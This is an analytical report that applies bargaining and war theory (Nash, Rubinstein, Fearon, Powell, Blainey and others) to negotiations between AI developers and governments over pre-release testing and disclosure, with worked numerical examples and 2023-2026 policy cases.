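# Bargaining Power and the Success or Failure of AI Safety Agreements Between Developers and Governments

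## Who negotiates over AI testing and disclosure, and what makes an agreement binding

Since 2023, governments have negotiated with a small number of developers over what outsiders may learn about advanced AI models, and how early. Developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The negotiations are mostly about pre-release testing and disclosure. Pre-release testing means that a government or an independent body examines a model before the public can use it. Disclosure means that a developer reports its safety plans, test results or incidents to a government or the public.

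Some of these talks have ended in laws, some in signed promises without penalties, and some in no agreement. Bargaining power, and in particular what each side believed about its own, might explain the difference. Scholars of war have argued over that idea for decades, but nobody appears to have tested it directly on negotiations about AI. The case for it there therefore rests on theory, evidence from other fields and a few recent episodes.

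### Two kinds of negotiation

The more common negotiations are between a developer and a government. The main American office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as CNA reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. This report calls it CAISI. Britain's equivalent is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

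*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, shows fairly clearly what a government wants from testing. Under the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, government evaluators can examine models before and after release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators see what a model can do without those limits. Besides assessing safety, the government wants to know how American AI compares with foreign AI.

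A failed Utah bill, HB 286, is a good example of the disclosure demanded of developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would have applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest of them would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

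Developers want to release on schedule, keep their methods secret, stay in profitable markets and know in advance what the law will require. Speed matters because rivals are close behind. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that Google's management declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Legal certainty is the aim the industry states most openly. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, told a Washington panel that companies need one consistent standard across all 50 states. Secrecy seems to suit both developers and governments at times. Many details of the federal process for advanced models were still confidential when Tucker wrote *The government's AI guardrails are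 taking shape behind closed doors* (2026).

In the second kind of negotiation, a government deals with another government whose developers would have to comply. The developers don't sign the agreement themselves, but their own government may defend their interests. The United States was among the first signatories of the Council of Europe's AI treaty in 2024, but Kraus notes that it sought exemptions for private companies. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing European rules for general-purpose models. A former French minister who co-founded Mistral, a French developer, warned that heavy compliance costs could kill the company.

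The two kinds of talks interfere with each other. At some point before October 2026, the Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with UK AISI, then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story that The Straits Times relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). While the request stood, a developer willing to let Britain test its models had to consider that this might displease the US government, which was not part of the developer's talks with Britain.

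A government can also be more than one party. CAISI answered for a while to both the Commerce Department and the White House, and a White House official blamed poor coordination between them for a plan to move three of its senior staff, CNA reported. American states also pursue their own aims. The phrase "the government's belief about its power" is therefore less precise than it sounds.

### What each side can do without a deal

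A house sale illustrates the basic terms of bargaining. Suppose a seller has a firm offer of $300,000 from someone else, and the buyer in the negotiation could get an equally good house nearby for $340,000. These are their no-deal payoffs, or what each gets if the talks fail. Any price between $300,000 and $340,000 leaves both better off than walking away, and these prices make up the bargaining range. If the seller's other offer rises to $350,000, no such price exists. Rowe's teaching note *More Terms in Negotiation* calls this a negative bargaining range and adds that no settlement will follow unless somebody's limit changes.

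Bargaining power is the ability to obtain better terms. It comes mainly from having a good no-deal payoff (what a party gets if there is no agreement), being patient, and being able to worsen the other side's no-deal payoff. A home seller with another offer of $330,000 will probably get a higher price than one with another offer of $300,000. A buyer who must move in before the school term starts will probably pay more than one who can wait until spring. A buyer who persuades a rival bidder to look elsewhere gains power by worsening the seller's no-deal payoff, even though her own is unchanged.

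Unlike the buyer and seller in the house example, a developer and the government of the country where it operates must keep dealing with each other if talks fail. *BATNAs in Negotiation*, by the negotiation scholar Sebenius (2017), criticises the habit of treating a party's no-deal payoff, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement" (BATNA), as whatever it can get independently of its counterpart. A dockworkers' union and the shipping companies will still be dealing with each other after talks fail, and the best alternative to signing today may be to keep talking while the other side's position weakens. Sebenius suggests asking what will happen to both parties after a refusal.

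If negotiations fail, a government may turn to legislation. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models. The credibility of such a threat depends on whether the bill has the votes to pass. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring found support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks but thought that divided government left the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

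Governments can also act more quickly by withholding contracts, opening investigations or going to court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". OpenAI then announced agreements giving four outside evaluators deep access to its systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI also tied the agreements to commitments it had already made to the White House, so it is unclear whether the lawsuit prompted them.

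Governments can use trade measures to pressure one another. Washington decides which Chinese companies may buy advanced American chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Washington had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 of these chips, none of which had shipped. In February 2025, President Trump issued an order that threatened tariffs against foreign measures, such as digital services taxes, that burden American technology companies. A country considering strict rules for American developers has to include this threat in its expected payoff, both with and without a deal.

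A developer can delay a release, leave a market, lobby or sue. Leaving is perhaps the least believable threat. When Schruers raised it on the Washington panel, he was talking about compliance costs for smaller businesses, and a leading developer seems less likely to give up California. Lobbying has a mixed record. CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, at a hearing in March 2026 and asked for a veto in May, but the governor signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In summer 2025, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Schruers has warned that overly restrictive rules "may invite legal challenge".

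Nearly all of these options hurt the side that uses them. A delayed release costs the developer revenue, and a blocked chip sale costs an American manufacturer. Much of a threat's value therefore depends on whether the other side thinks anyone would carry it out. Sebenius quotes a pharmaceutical executive who used to call six other companies whenever a deal looked possible. The calls changed both the other side's view of him and his view of himself.

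### Four grades of outcome

Comparing cases requires a common measure of how the talks ended. The usual starting point in international relations is *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which describes commitments along three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which the parties are legally bound. Precision is how exactly the rule defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority a third party has to interpret and apply the rule. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, for example, is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a declaration on European security, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding.

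Their scheme yields eight combinations, which is too many for a handful of AI cases. Four grades will do.

| Grade | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement | A law, contract or treaty states a legal consequence for breach | California's disclosure law, in effect since January 2026 |
| Voluntary agreement with dates or named duties | The parties sign or announce specific steps, with no stated legal consequence | The steps that signatories of a White House accord accepted in December 2026 |
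| Talks or principles only | The parties meet or announce general aims, and nobody takes on a duty that an outsider could check | US talks with developers over release standards, as they stood in July 2026 |
| Collapse | The talks end, or a bill dies, and the parties have no deal | Utah's HB 286 |

The top grade is reserved for agreements that are legally binding, because Abbott and colleagues give weight to legal obligation, and precision separates the second grade from the third. Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that the American government was still negotiating voluntary standards for the release of advanced models in July 2026. By December, the signatories of the White House accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.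 An outsider can check whether they did so. The signatories' boards also "will aim to" have a committee review compliance by the end of January 2027, a considerably weaker commitment even though it has a date.

The scale omits delegation, which is a weakness because a promise verified by an outside auditor gets the same grade as one that nobody verifies.

The grades also measure only legal form. Abbott and colleagues point out that a non-binding declaration can have the same content as a treaty or statute, and they deliberately leave strictness and compliance out of their definition. California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. CAISI's agreements give officials access to the unreleased models themselves, though the announcement mentions no penalty for a developer that backs out. The law gets the higher grade, but an official who cares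 mainly about testing might prefer the agreements.

Some agreements will be hard to grade. A voluntary promise can still have legal effects if a company breaks it after describing it to regulators or investors. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, tells companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Despite this risk, an agreement remains voluntary unless it states a consequence for breaking it. Confidential terms are a worse problem, because a grade can only reflect what the parties have made public.

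### When a law counts as a bargain

A legislature can pass a law without developers' consent, but in practice developers often negotiate the text and both sides give something up, which makes the law a kind of agreement. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, shows what the exchange can look like. It deals with risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and in its original form it would have barred states from adding new obligations in those areas, a restriction known as preemption. The industry badly wants preemption, and Broadband Breakfast asked ahead of the December panel whether companies would accept audits, incident reporting or whistleblower protections in return.

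The scale also includes laws for a practical reason, which is that its top grade would have very little in it without them. Federal measures for frontier AI are largely voluntary, and the binding duties in California, New York and Illinois come from state laws, as Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, explains.

A law counts as a binding agreement if developers, or trade groups acting for them, negotiated its wording with the people who wrote it. CCIA's hearing testimony and veto request are evidence that the industry fought Connecticut's SB 5, but opposition alone does not make the law an agreement. Unless the industry also bargained over the text, SB 5 is better understood as government action taken without a deal, and counting it as an agreement would misclassify a failed negotiation as a successful one.

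Even with that rule, a developer that conceded nearly every point in the drafting still appears as a party to an agreement, although it could never have refused. Someone outside the negotiation may also decide the outcome. Utah's HB 286 passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate (Keith reports that its sponsor withdrew it). The developers' and Utah legislators' views of their relative strength may have had little to do with the result.

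### Three versions of the question

The question is whether each side's beliefs about bargaining power, held before the talks ended, predict which of the four grades the talks reach. People who ask it tend to confuse three different predictors.

Which side is stronger depends on what each would actually get without a deal. In the house sale, a seller with another offer of $330,000 is stronger than one with an offer of $300,000. Either seller can still close a deal, and strength mostly decides the price. It prevents a deal only when one side's alternative is so good that no price is acceptable to both.

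"Who thinks it is stronger?" is about perceived power, which is what a party believes about its own and the other side's bargaining power. A seller who expects $350,000 from another buyer will turn down $335,000, even if his real alternative is $300,000.

Whether the two sides agree on who is stronger matters more in negotiations between developers and governments than in house sales. A house's buyer and seller have separate alternatives, and each can be right about their own, but developers and governments are often predicting the same event. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a strict law at one in ten and the government puts it at six in ten. The developer will give up little to avoid the law, and the government will ask a lot for dropping it. If both had put the chance at six in ten, the developer would have offered more, and if both had put it at one in ten, the government would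 have settled for less. They could have signed an agreement in either case, a result that formal bargaining models make precise.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey made the third version famous in *The Causes of War*. In a passage quoted in a Hoover Institution review, he traces most wars to a crisis that the two sides cannot resolve because they hold "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power". He also thought that war is less likely when one side is clearly stronger than when the two are evenly matched, as Kirkus Reviews noted in 1973. The two claims are compatible, since the sides can more easily agree on the balance of power when it is lopsided. They are also hard to test separately, because a deal between a powerful government and a weak developer is evidence for both the first predictor and the third. Cases are more useful when the weaker side doesn't realize it is weaker, or when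 both sides recognize that they are evenly matched.

Blainey was writing about wars, and a war eventually shows who was stronger. Talks over AI seldom produce so clear a test, although an election may come close. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. On 19 November Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, released an outline that would let stronger state laws survive, weakening the override the industry had sought. Lau and colleagues write that her Republican co-author had not accepted the new version and that she was considering going ahead without him.

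## How beliefs about power affect whether a deal is struck

A numerical example shows when a belief about power prevents a deal and when it only changes the terms. Suppose a developer and a government are negotiating over pre-release testing, and a deal would be worth a combined 100 to them. Each term shifts some of that value between the two sides. Three extra weeks of testing before a release shift value to the government, and relief from state laws shifts some back to the developer.

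This assumes that the parties can split the 100 in any proportion, but some demands look all-or-nothing, such as whether officials may examine an unreleased model at all. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) doubted that all-or-nothing issues explain many wars, because states can nearly always compensate each other with money or a concession on another issue, as when the United States bought Alaska from Russia. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors originally proposed this kind of exchange, trading audits for preemption.

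### Power changes the price

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash set out a few conditions for a reasonable division, including that the parties waste nothing and that two parties in identical positions get identical shares. He proved that only one rule meets them all, which is to choose the split that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over having no deal. When they are dividing something like money, this means each party gets what it would have had without a deal, and they share the rest equally.

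Suppose a deal is worth 100 in total, and without one the developer would get 40 and the government 20. The deal then creates a surplus of 40. If they split it equally, the developer ends up with 60 and the government with 40. Suppose the government can cut the developer's no-deal payoff to 10, perhaps by bringing a strict bill close to passage. The surplus rises to 70, and an equal split leaves the developer with 45 and the government with 55. The parties sign in both cases, but the threat raises the government's payoff by 15.

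The two sides had to sign, because Nash's conditions rule out any outcome that leaves both worse off than they could be. His rule helps calculate how much a threat is worth, but it doesn't explain why anyone would give up 40 or 70 points they could have shared.

In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled bargaining as two players taking turns making offers, with both losing time whenever an offer is refused. According to *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), if the players are rational and have full information, the model has only one equilibrium, in which the second player accepts the first offer.

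The more patient a side is relative to the other, the larger its share of a deal's value. Suppose a deal is worth 100, neither side gets anything without one, and each round of delay reduces its value to both sides by a tenth. A developer that makes the first offer then gets about 53. If each round instead reduces the value by a fifth for the government and a tenth for the developer, the developer gets about 71. If those rates are reversed, it gets about 36, even though it still makes the first offer. A developer with a launch date and close rivals is impatient, and so is a legislature in the last week of its session.

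When a bargaining range exists, talks fail only if there is a problem with what the parties know or what they can promise.

### When both sides expect to do well without a deal

Suppose a developer thinks a strict law has a one in ten chance of passing, while the government thinks the chance is six in ten. If talks fail and the law passes, the developer gets 24 and the government gets 70. If talks fail and no law passes, the developer gets 64 and the government gets 20. In either case, some of the 100 they are bargaining over is lost to lawsuits, delays or tests that nobody runs.

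The developer expects 60 without a deal because it puts the chance at one in ten, while the government expects 50 because it puts the chance at six in ten. They would need at least 110 between them to accept a deal, but a deal provides only 100, so no agreement could satisfy both. This is mutual optimism, in which the two sides' estimates of their own no-deal payoffs add up to more than a deal could give them.

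Yet a deal could leave both sides better off whatever the true chance of the law, because their real no-deal payoffs always add up to between 84 and 94, less than the 100 that a deal would divide. If the government is right about the odds, the developer's real no-deal payoff is 40, and both would gain from a deal that gave the developer 45 and the government 55. If the developer is right, the government's real no-deal payoff is 25, and both would gain from a deal that gave the developer 65 and the government 35.

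According to Fearon, Blainey argued that most wars begin when the two sides disagree about their relative power. Blainey blamed this disagreement largely on mood, including patriotic fervor, crowd psychology and leaders' tendency to surround themselves with yes-men.

Fearon asked whether rational leaders could end up in the same position. He reasoned that two rational people with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one of them must know something the other doesn't. But each leader can work that out too, and one who knows that the enemy has secrets should doubt his own forecast.

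Fey and Ramsay (2007) proved this suspicion in *Mutual Optimism and War*, which introduces the proof with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to compare dice, the higher number wins and both pay a small fee. Otherwise the game is off. Alice would naively play with a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob would reason the same way, so he would play only with at least a 4, and Alice's 4 could at best tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or 6. Bob can follow this reasoning too, so a 5 can also at best tie, and both should play only with a 6. Two sixes tie, and a tie isn't worth the fee, so they never play.

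On this view, when a government turns down a decent offer, the developer should ask what the government knows about the votes. If both sides keep asking such questions, their estimates should converge until a deal becomes possible. Fey and Ramsay extend the result to parties who reason carelessly in some ways.

The proof depends on Alice being able to stop the game on her own, just as either country in Fey and Ramsay's model can bring about a settlement on its own. They chose this condition to separate mutual optimism from other causes of war. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that it lets one country impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. The condition matters a great deal for AI because negotiations over testing don't meet it. A developer that prefers a settlement cannot make a government accept its terms, and a single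 refusal is enough to end the talks.

Slantchev and Tarar use the standard model, in which one side makes a final offer and the other accepts or fights, and find that war occurs exactly when both sides are optimistic. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) consider models in which either side can start a war, including the standard one, and conclude that mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor sufficient for war.

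Fey and Ramsay and Slantchev and Tarar can both be right, because they define optimism differently. Fey and Ramsay call a country optimistic if it thinks fighting would be better than settling. Slantchev and Tarar require only that the side making the offer is fairly confident its opponent is weak when the opponent is actually strong. That side may prefer a settlement throughout but ask for too much.

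The looser meaning seems more useful for AI talks, since either party can walk out. Fey and Ramsay's reasoning still weakens the stricter claim. Careful negotiators who have watched each other for months shouldn't still expect to get 110 between them from a deal worth 100, though less careful ones might. Slantchev and Tarar point out that someone who thinks an opponent can't see the truth learns nothing from that opponent's willingness to fight. A developer convinced that officials don't understand the technology would learn as little from their refusals.

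### Low offers and bluffs

Talks can also fail when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose the government makes one final offer. Without a deal, the government would get 20 and the developer would get either 20 or 50, depending perhaps on how long its money would last if it had to postpone a release. Only the developer knows which figure is correct, and the government puts the chance of the lower one at p. Assume that the developer accepts any offer that at least matches its no-deal payoff.

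| Government's offer to the developer | If the developer's no-deal payoff is 20 | If it is 50 | Government's average payoff at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Deal, government keeps 50 | Deal, government keeps 50 | 50 |
| 20 | Deal, government keeps 80 | No deal, government gets 20 | 56 |

If the developer accepts the low offer with probability p, the offer brings the government 80p + 20(1 − p) on average, or 20 + 60p. That is more than the 50 it would get from the safe offer whenever p is above 0.5. At p = 0.6, the government therefore makes the low offer, and the talks fail 40% of the time. Each failure wastes 30 points, because the government gets 20 and the developer 50 when they could have shared 100.

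The true no-deal payoffs add up to 70 when these talks fail, so there is no mutual optimism in the strict sense. Slantchev and Tarar would still call both sides optimistic, because the government reasonably thinks the developer is probably weak and the developer knows that it is strong.

As the government becomes more confident that the developer is weak, talks first fail more often and then less often. When it puts the probability of weakness (p) at 0.45, it plays safe and the talks always succeed. At p = 0.55 they fail 45% of the time, but at p = 0.9 they fail only 10% of the time, because a government that is nearly sure the developer is weak is usually right. If its confidence is misplaced, the talks fail far more often. A researcher who expected more confident governments to have more failed talks could easily miss this pattern.

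In the example, real power also affects whether there is a deal. A government that would get 40 without a deal loses less from a refusal, so it gambles once p exceeds 0.25, while a government that would get nothing gambles only once p exceeds 0.625. When both sides know all the payoffs, a better no-deal payoff only improves a party's terms, but when some payoffs are secret, it also makes that party more willing to risk ending up with no deal.

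Fearon used a model of this kind to correct Blainey, showing that two countries can agree completely about who would win a war and still fight because neither knows how much the other minds the losses. Similarly, a developer and a government might agree on how likely a strict law is to pass and still fail to reach a deal because the government misjudges how badly the law would hurt the developer.

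The government can't learn a developer's no-deal payoff by asking. A developer with a payoff of 20 would claim 50, because it would gain 30 points if the government believed it, and a developer with a payoff of 50 would give the same answer. The government would therefore make the same offer as before. Governments have a similar reason to bluff. One that lacks the votes to pass a bill would like developers to think it has a majority.

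Honest warnings are hard to tell from bluffs. In July 1914 Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The Germans gave this little weight, because they expected Russia to say so whether or not it would fight. "There is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg," the German foreign secretary wrote to his ambassador in London.

Sometimes the stronger side would like to prove its strength, but doing so would weaken it. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had told them this, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it. An attorney general preparing to sue a developer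 has a similar problem, because describing the evidence would make the threat more believable but also help the defense.

A claim is more believable when a developer has to give something up to make it. In the low-offer example, a weak developer gains 30 points by passing for a strong one, so a signal is convincing only if a weak developer would lose more than 30 points by sending it. Fearon worries that the most effective signals tend to be dangerous. Mobilizing troops, for example, shows resolve because it brings war closer. A developer could show that it can do without a country's market by pulling a product out of it, but it would then already be taking some of the losses that failed talks would bring.

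A party may also hold out to avoid looking weak to others. Fearon notes that a state may fight a costly war so that other states don't conclude that it gives in easily. A large developer deals with Washington, Brussels, London and several state capitals. If it accepts 20 from one of them, the rest may infer that it is weak, so it might refuse an offer that it would accept if it dealt with only one government.

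The model can't predict which talks will fail. At p = 0.6 it implies that four in ten will, but which ones fail depends on facts that the government couldn't see. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) draws a similar conclusion about wars and compares explaining any single war to explaining why a coin came up heads. This is a serious limit when there are only a few AI negotiations to study, because a single outcome is hardly evidence for or against a theory that predicts both successes and failures.

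### When power is about to shift

The longer two sides deal with each other, the less private information should remain between them. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years, according to figures that Powell takes from Fearon's later work. After a few years of fighting, the two sides usually know each other's strength and tactics quite well, so private information cannot easily explain why they keep fighting. Governments and developers have been negotiating since 2023, so it is also becoming a less convincing explanation for any failure to agree.

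Powell's alternative requires no secrets. For example, a government and a developer might bargain twice, over this year's models and next year's, with 100 at stake each time. The government is strong now. If it acts alone by passing a strict law that covers both years, it gets 60 in each round, or 120 in all. The developer gets 30 in each round, and the remaining 10 is lost to lawsuits and delay. If the government holds off, the developer will be much stronger next year and able to get 90 without a deal.

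The developer can offer the government at most the whole 100 this year. It can promise any amount for next year, but once it can get 90 on its own it won't accept less, so the government cannot count on more than 10. Waiting is therefore worth at most 110 to the government, so it passes the law and gets 120 instead.

Both sides in this example have complete information, yet they end up worse off than they could have been. A split of 65 to 35 in each round would have given the government 130 and the developer 70, compared with 120 and 60 under the law. They cannot sign that deal because the developer would abandon it in the second year. This is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot credibly promise to keep a deal after its power or interests change.

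Whether bargaining breaks down depends on the size of the shift. If the developer's no-deal payoff were going to rise to 75 instead of 90, it could credibly leave the government 25 next year. Waiting would then be worth up to 125 to the government, giving it a reason to negotiate. The break-even point is a no-deal payoff of 80. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the parties save by agreeing. A slow change of the same total size may do no harm, because the parties can adjust the terms as they go.

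Fearon argues that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear being attacked. A government could likewise trust a developer completely and still legislate early because it expects a much worse bargain next year.

More information doesn't help here and can make a deal less likely. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Pre-release testing might have a similar effect if the results convinced officials that developers' power was growing quickly and that little time was left to legislate.

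It is less clear whether fast growth in AI capabilities strengthens developers. A government that depends on a company's models for defense is less able to threaten that company. But more capable models also frighten voters, who may then elect legislators who want stricter laws. By Powell's logic, whichever side expects to lose power wants to settle now, so in that case the developer has reason to push for favorable federal legislation before the next election.

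At least within one country, a developer should find it easier than a government to make its promises about the future credible. A developer that expects to grow stronger can sign a contract that a court will enforce, or accept a law with penalties. A legislature that expects to grow stronger can do much less to reassure anyone, since its successors can amend whatever it passes. Powell lists the inability of one Congress to bind another among the sources of commitment problems. Two governments bargaining with each other have no court above them to enforce a deal.

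Writers on AI have mostly applied these ideas to other parties. A LessWrong post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, argues that private information and especially commitment problems make a pre-emptive war more likely before one state develops superintelligence. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list both problems among the risk factors for conflict between AI agents.

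*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the most detailed treatment of commitment. It examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use far more powerful AI to threaten their survival. If the United States cannot convince them, a rival might start a war to stop it from getting such systems. In the paper's formal model, a rival must decide whether to fight a country before knowing whether that country is restrained or aggressive. In the basic version, a promise of restraint works only if an aggressive country would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking the promise.

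In the two-round example, under the 65 to 35 split, the developer could raise its second-year payoff from 35 to 90 by breaking the deal. To deter this, the penalty would have to be at least 55, more than half the value of a year's bargain. Spending money in advance to show good faith wouldn't help, because a developer that had already given up 20 would still gain 55 by breaking its word. A developer that intended to break it would have even more reason to pay the 20.

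Patell and Guest see more promise in assets that a country forfeits if it breaks its word. For instance, the United States might house many AI chips in a place it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them. They stress how speculative this is and warn that a sum that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country with powerful AI. Fixed fines in AI laws have the same weakness if developers' revenues grow fast enough.

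Another problem is that intentions change. The people in charge leave office, and those who stay may want different things once they have more power. Governments that negotiate with developers face elections, so a developer has to judge the next administration as well as the present one.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure whether power will shift, and the two-round example supports this. Suppose the developer's no-deal payoff might jump to 90 next year or stay at 30, and that if it stays at 30, the developer could credibly leave the government 70. If the government thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, waiting is worth up to 140 to it, compared with 120 from acting alone. It gives up on a deal only if it thinks the chance of a jump is above five in six. A government that overestimates how fast developers are gaining power could therefore abandon talks that would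 have succeeded.

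## Why agreements fail after the terms are settled

A government and a developer may agree on who is stronger and what a fair deal would be, yet still fail to reach an agreement or make it last. Someone has to check that both sides comply, each side's own people have to approve the deal, and its terms have to remain acceptable to both sides for years. The parties often foresee these problems and end talks before signing, so the failure can look to outsiders like a disagreement over terms.

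### Holding out for better terms

In the 1980s many scholars of international cooperation argued that rivals keep their agreements when they expect to go on dealing with each other, because each can punish the other's cheating later. Fearon (1998) accepts this in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* but adds that expecting a long future together also gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms.

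His model has two stages. Two states first choose between two deals, each favoring a different state, and the state that gives in first gets the deal that is worse for it. They then carry out the deal, and either can cheat until the other notices.

Suppose a developer and a government accept that pre-release testing will happen but disagree about whether it should take one week or four. For each side, its preferred deal is worth 1 a year more than the other deal, and having no deal is worth 5 a year less than the other deal. If they discount future benefits by 10% a year, the preferred deal is worth 10 more in today's terms. A side that holds out for a month loses about 0.4, so holding out is worthwhile if the other side has at least a 4% chance of giving in that month. In the slowest of the model's equilibria, each side gives in at exactly that rate, and the stand-off lasts a year on average.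 At a discount rate of 5%, the preferred deal is worth 20 more, a 2% chance is enough, and the average stand-off lasts two years.

The stand-off is also shorter when the benefits of cooperating will soon run out. A developer and a government should therefore agree sooner on testing a single model than on a federal law that overrides state rules for decades, even if their relative power is the same in both cases.

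The result depends on there being only two deals to choose from. If the parties can agree on something in between, and each knows how much the other loses by waiting, they should settle at once, as in Rubinstein's model. Delay can return when each side knows only its own losses, because a side that loses little by waiting may wait to prove it. In Fearon's own version with private losses, the side that loses less from having no deal holds out longer and usually gets the deal it prefers. The stand-off happens because neither knows beforehand which side that is, so beliefs about power matter here too.

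Expectations about enforcement affect the talks before they begin. A deal is easier to enforce when the parties care about the future, can detect cheating quickly, would gain little by cheating and would suffer without the deal. Lopsided terms are harder to enforce because the side with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat. Parties that expect any deal to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain hard over one. Fearon expects them to discuss monitoring, sign something vague or not negotiate at all.

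This makes the evidence on enforcement hard to interpret. Fearon cites a study of the 1978 Bonn economic summit that found little sign that fear of cheating hampered the talks. But governments that feared cheating enough would probably not have held serious talks at all. Similarly, when AI talks produce only general principles, the parties may have doubted that anyone could enforce anything more specific, whatever they thought about each other's power.

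### Too little access or too much

Rivals could in principle remove the fear of cheating by letting inspectors see everything. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they seldom do because inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn things that would help in an attack. A deal therefore has to give inspectors enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting government would rather exploit what it learned than keep the deal.

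A simplified version of their first condition shows how much access officials need. Suppose a developer has promised not to use a new model inside the company until officials have tested it. Breaking the promise has a one in ten chance of producing a breakthrough worth 100 more to the developer than having no deal, and hiding the breach reduces its payoff by 2, so the expected gain is 8 before counting the loss of the deal. The deal is worth 20 to the developer, which loses it if a breakthrough reveals the breach or if officials catch an unsuccessful attempt. If officials catch unsuccessful attempts with probability t, the developer loses the 20 with probability 0.1 + 0.9t. The expected loss equals the expected gain when 20 × (0.1 + 0.9t) = 8, or t = 1/3, so officials need enough access to catch at least one third of unsuccessful attempts.

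Now suppose that each level of access has the following effects.

| What officials can see | Chance of catching a breach | Developer's expected loss from exposed secrets |
|---|---|---|
| The public version of the model | 10% | 1 |
| The unreleased model without safeguards | 40% | 25 |
| The model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and training records | 80% | 60 |

Access to the public version doesn't give officials the one in three chance they need, and at either of the other levels of access, the developer's expected loss is more than the 20 it gains from the deal. No level satisfies both sides, even though each judges the other's power correctly. They could have a deal if officials tested the unreleased model on the developer's premises and this cut the developer's expected loss from 25 to 15.

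American and Soviet negotiators found a solution of this kind in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspecting medium-range missile sites at any time and place, then realized it couldn't accept such inspections of its own sites. The later proposal gave inspectors access to one production facility, where a sensor could identify banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman credit the 1987 treaty largely to this change and to a Soviet reassessment of how much inspections would expose.

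The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programs also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at the sites that mattered most for the regime's safety. Senior American officials took this as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons. A government could make the same mistake about a developer that refuses to share a model because it fears leaks.

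Inspection can also threaten a party's reputation for strength. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, which would have made France doubt Britain's promise to protect it. A developer has a similar reason to keep testers out if its safeguards are weaker than its rivals believe, although officials might interpret the refusal as confidence.

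*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 military technologies to find which make this problem worst. It compares how easily an observer can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is in wide use. Technologies with both problems fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone".

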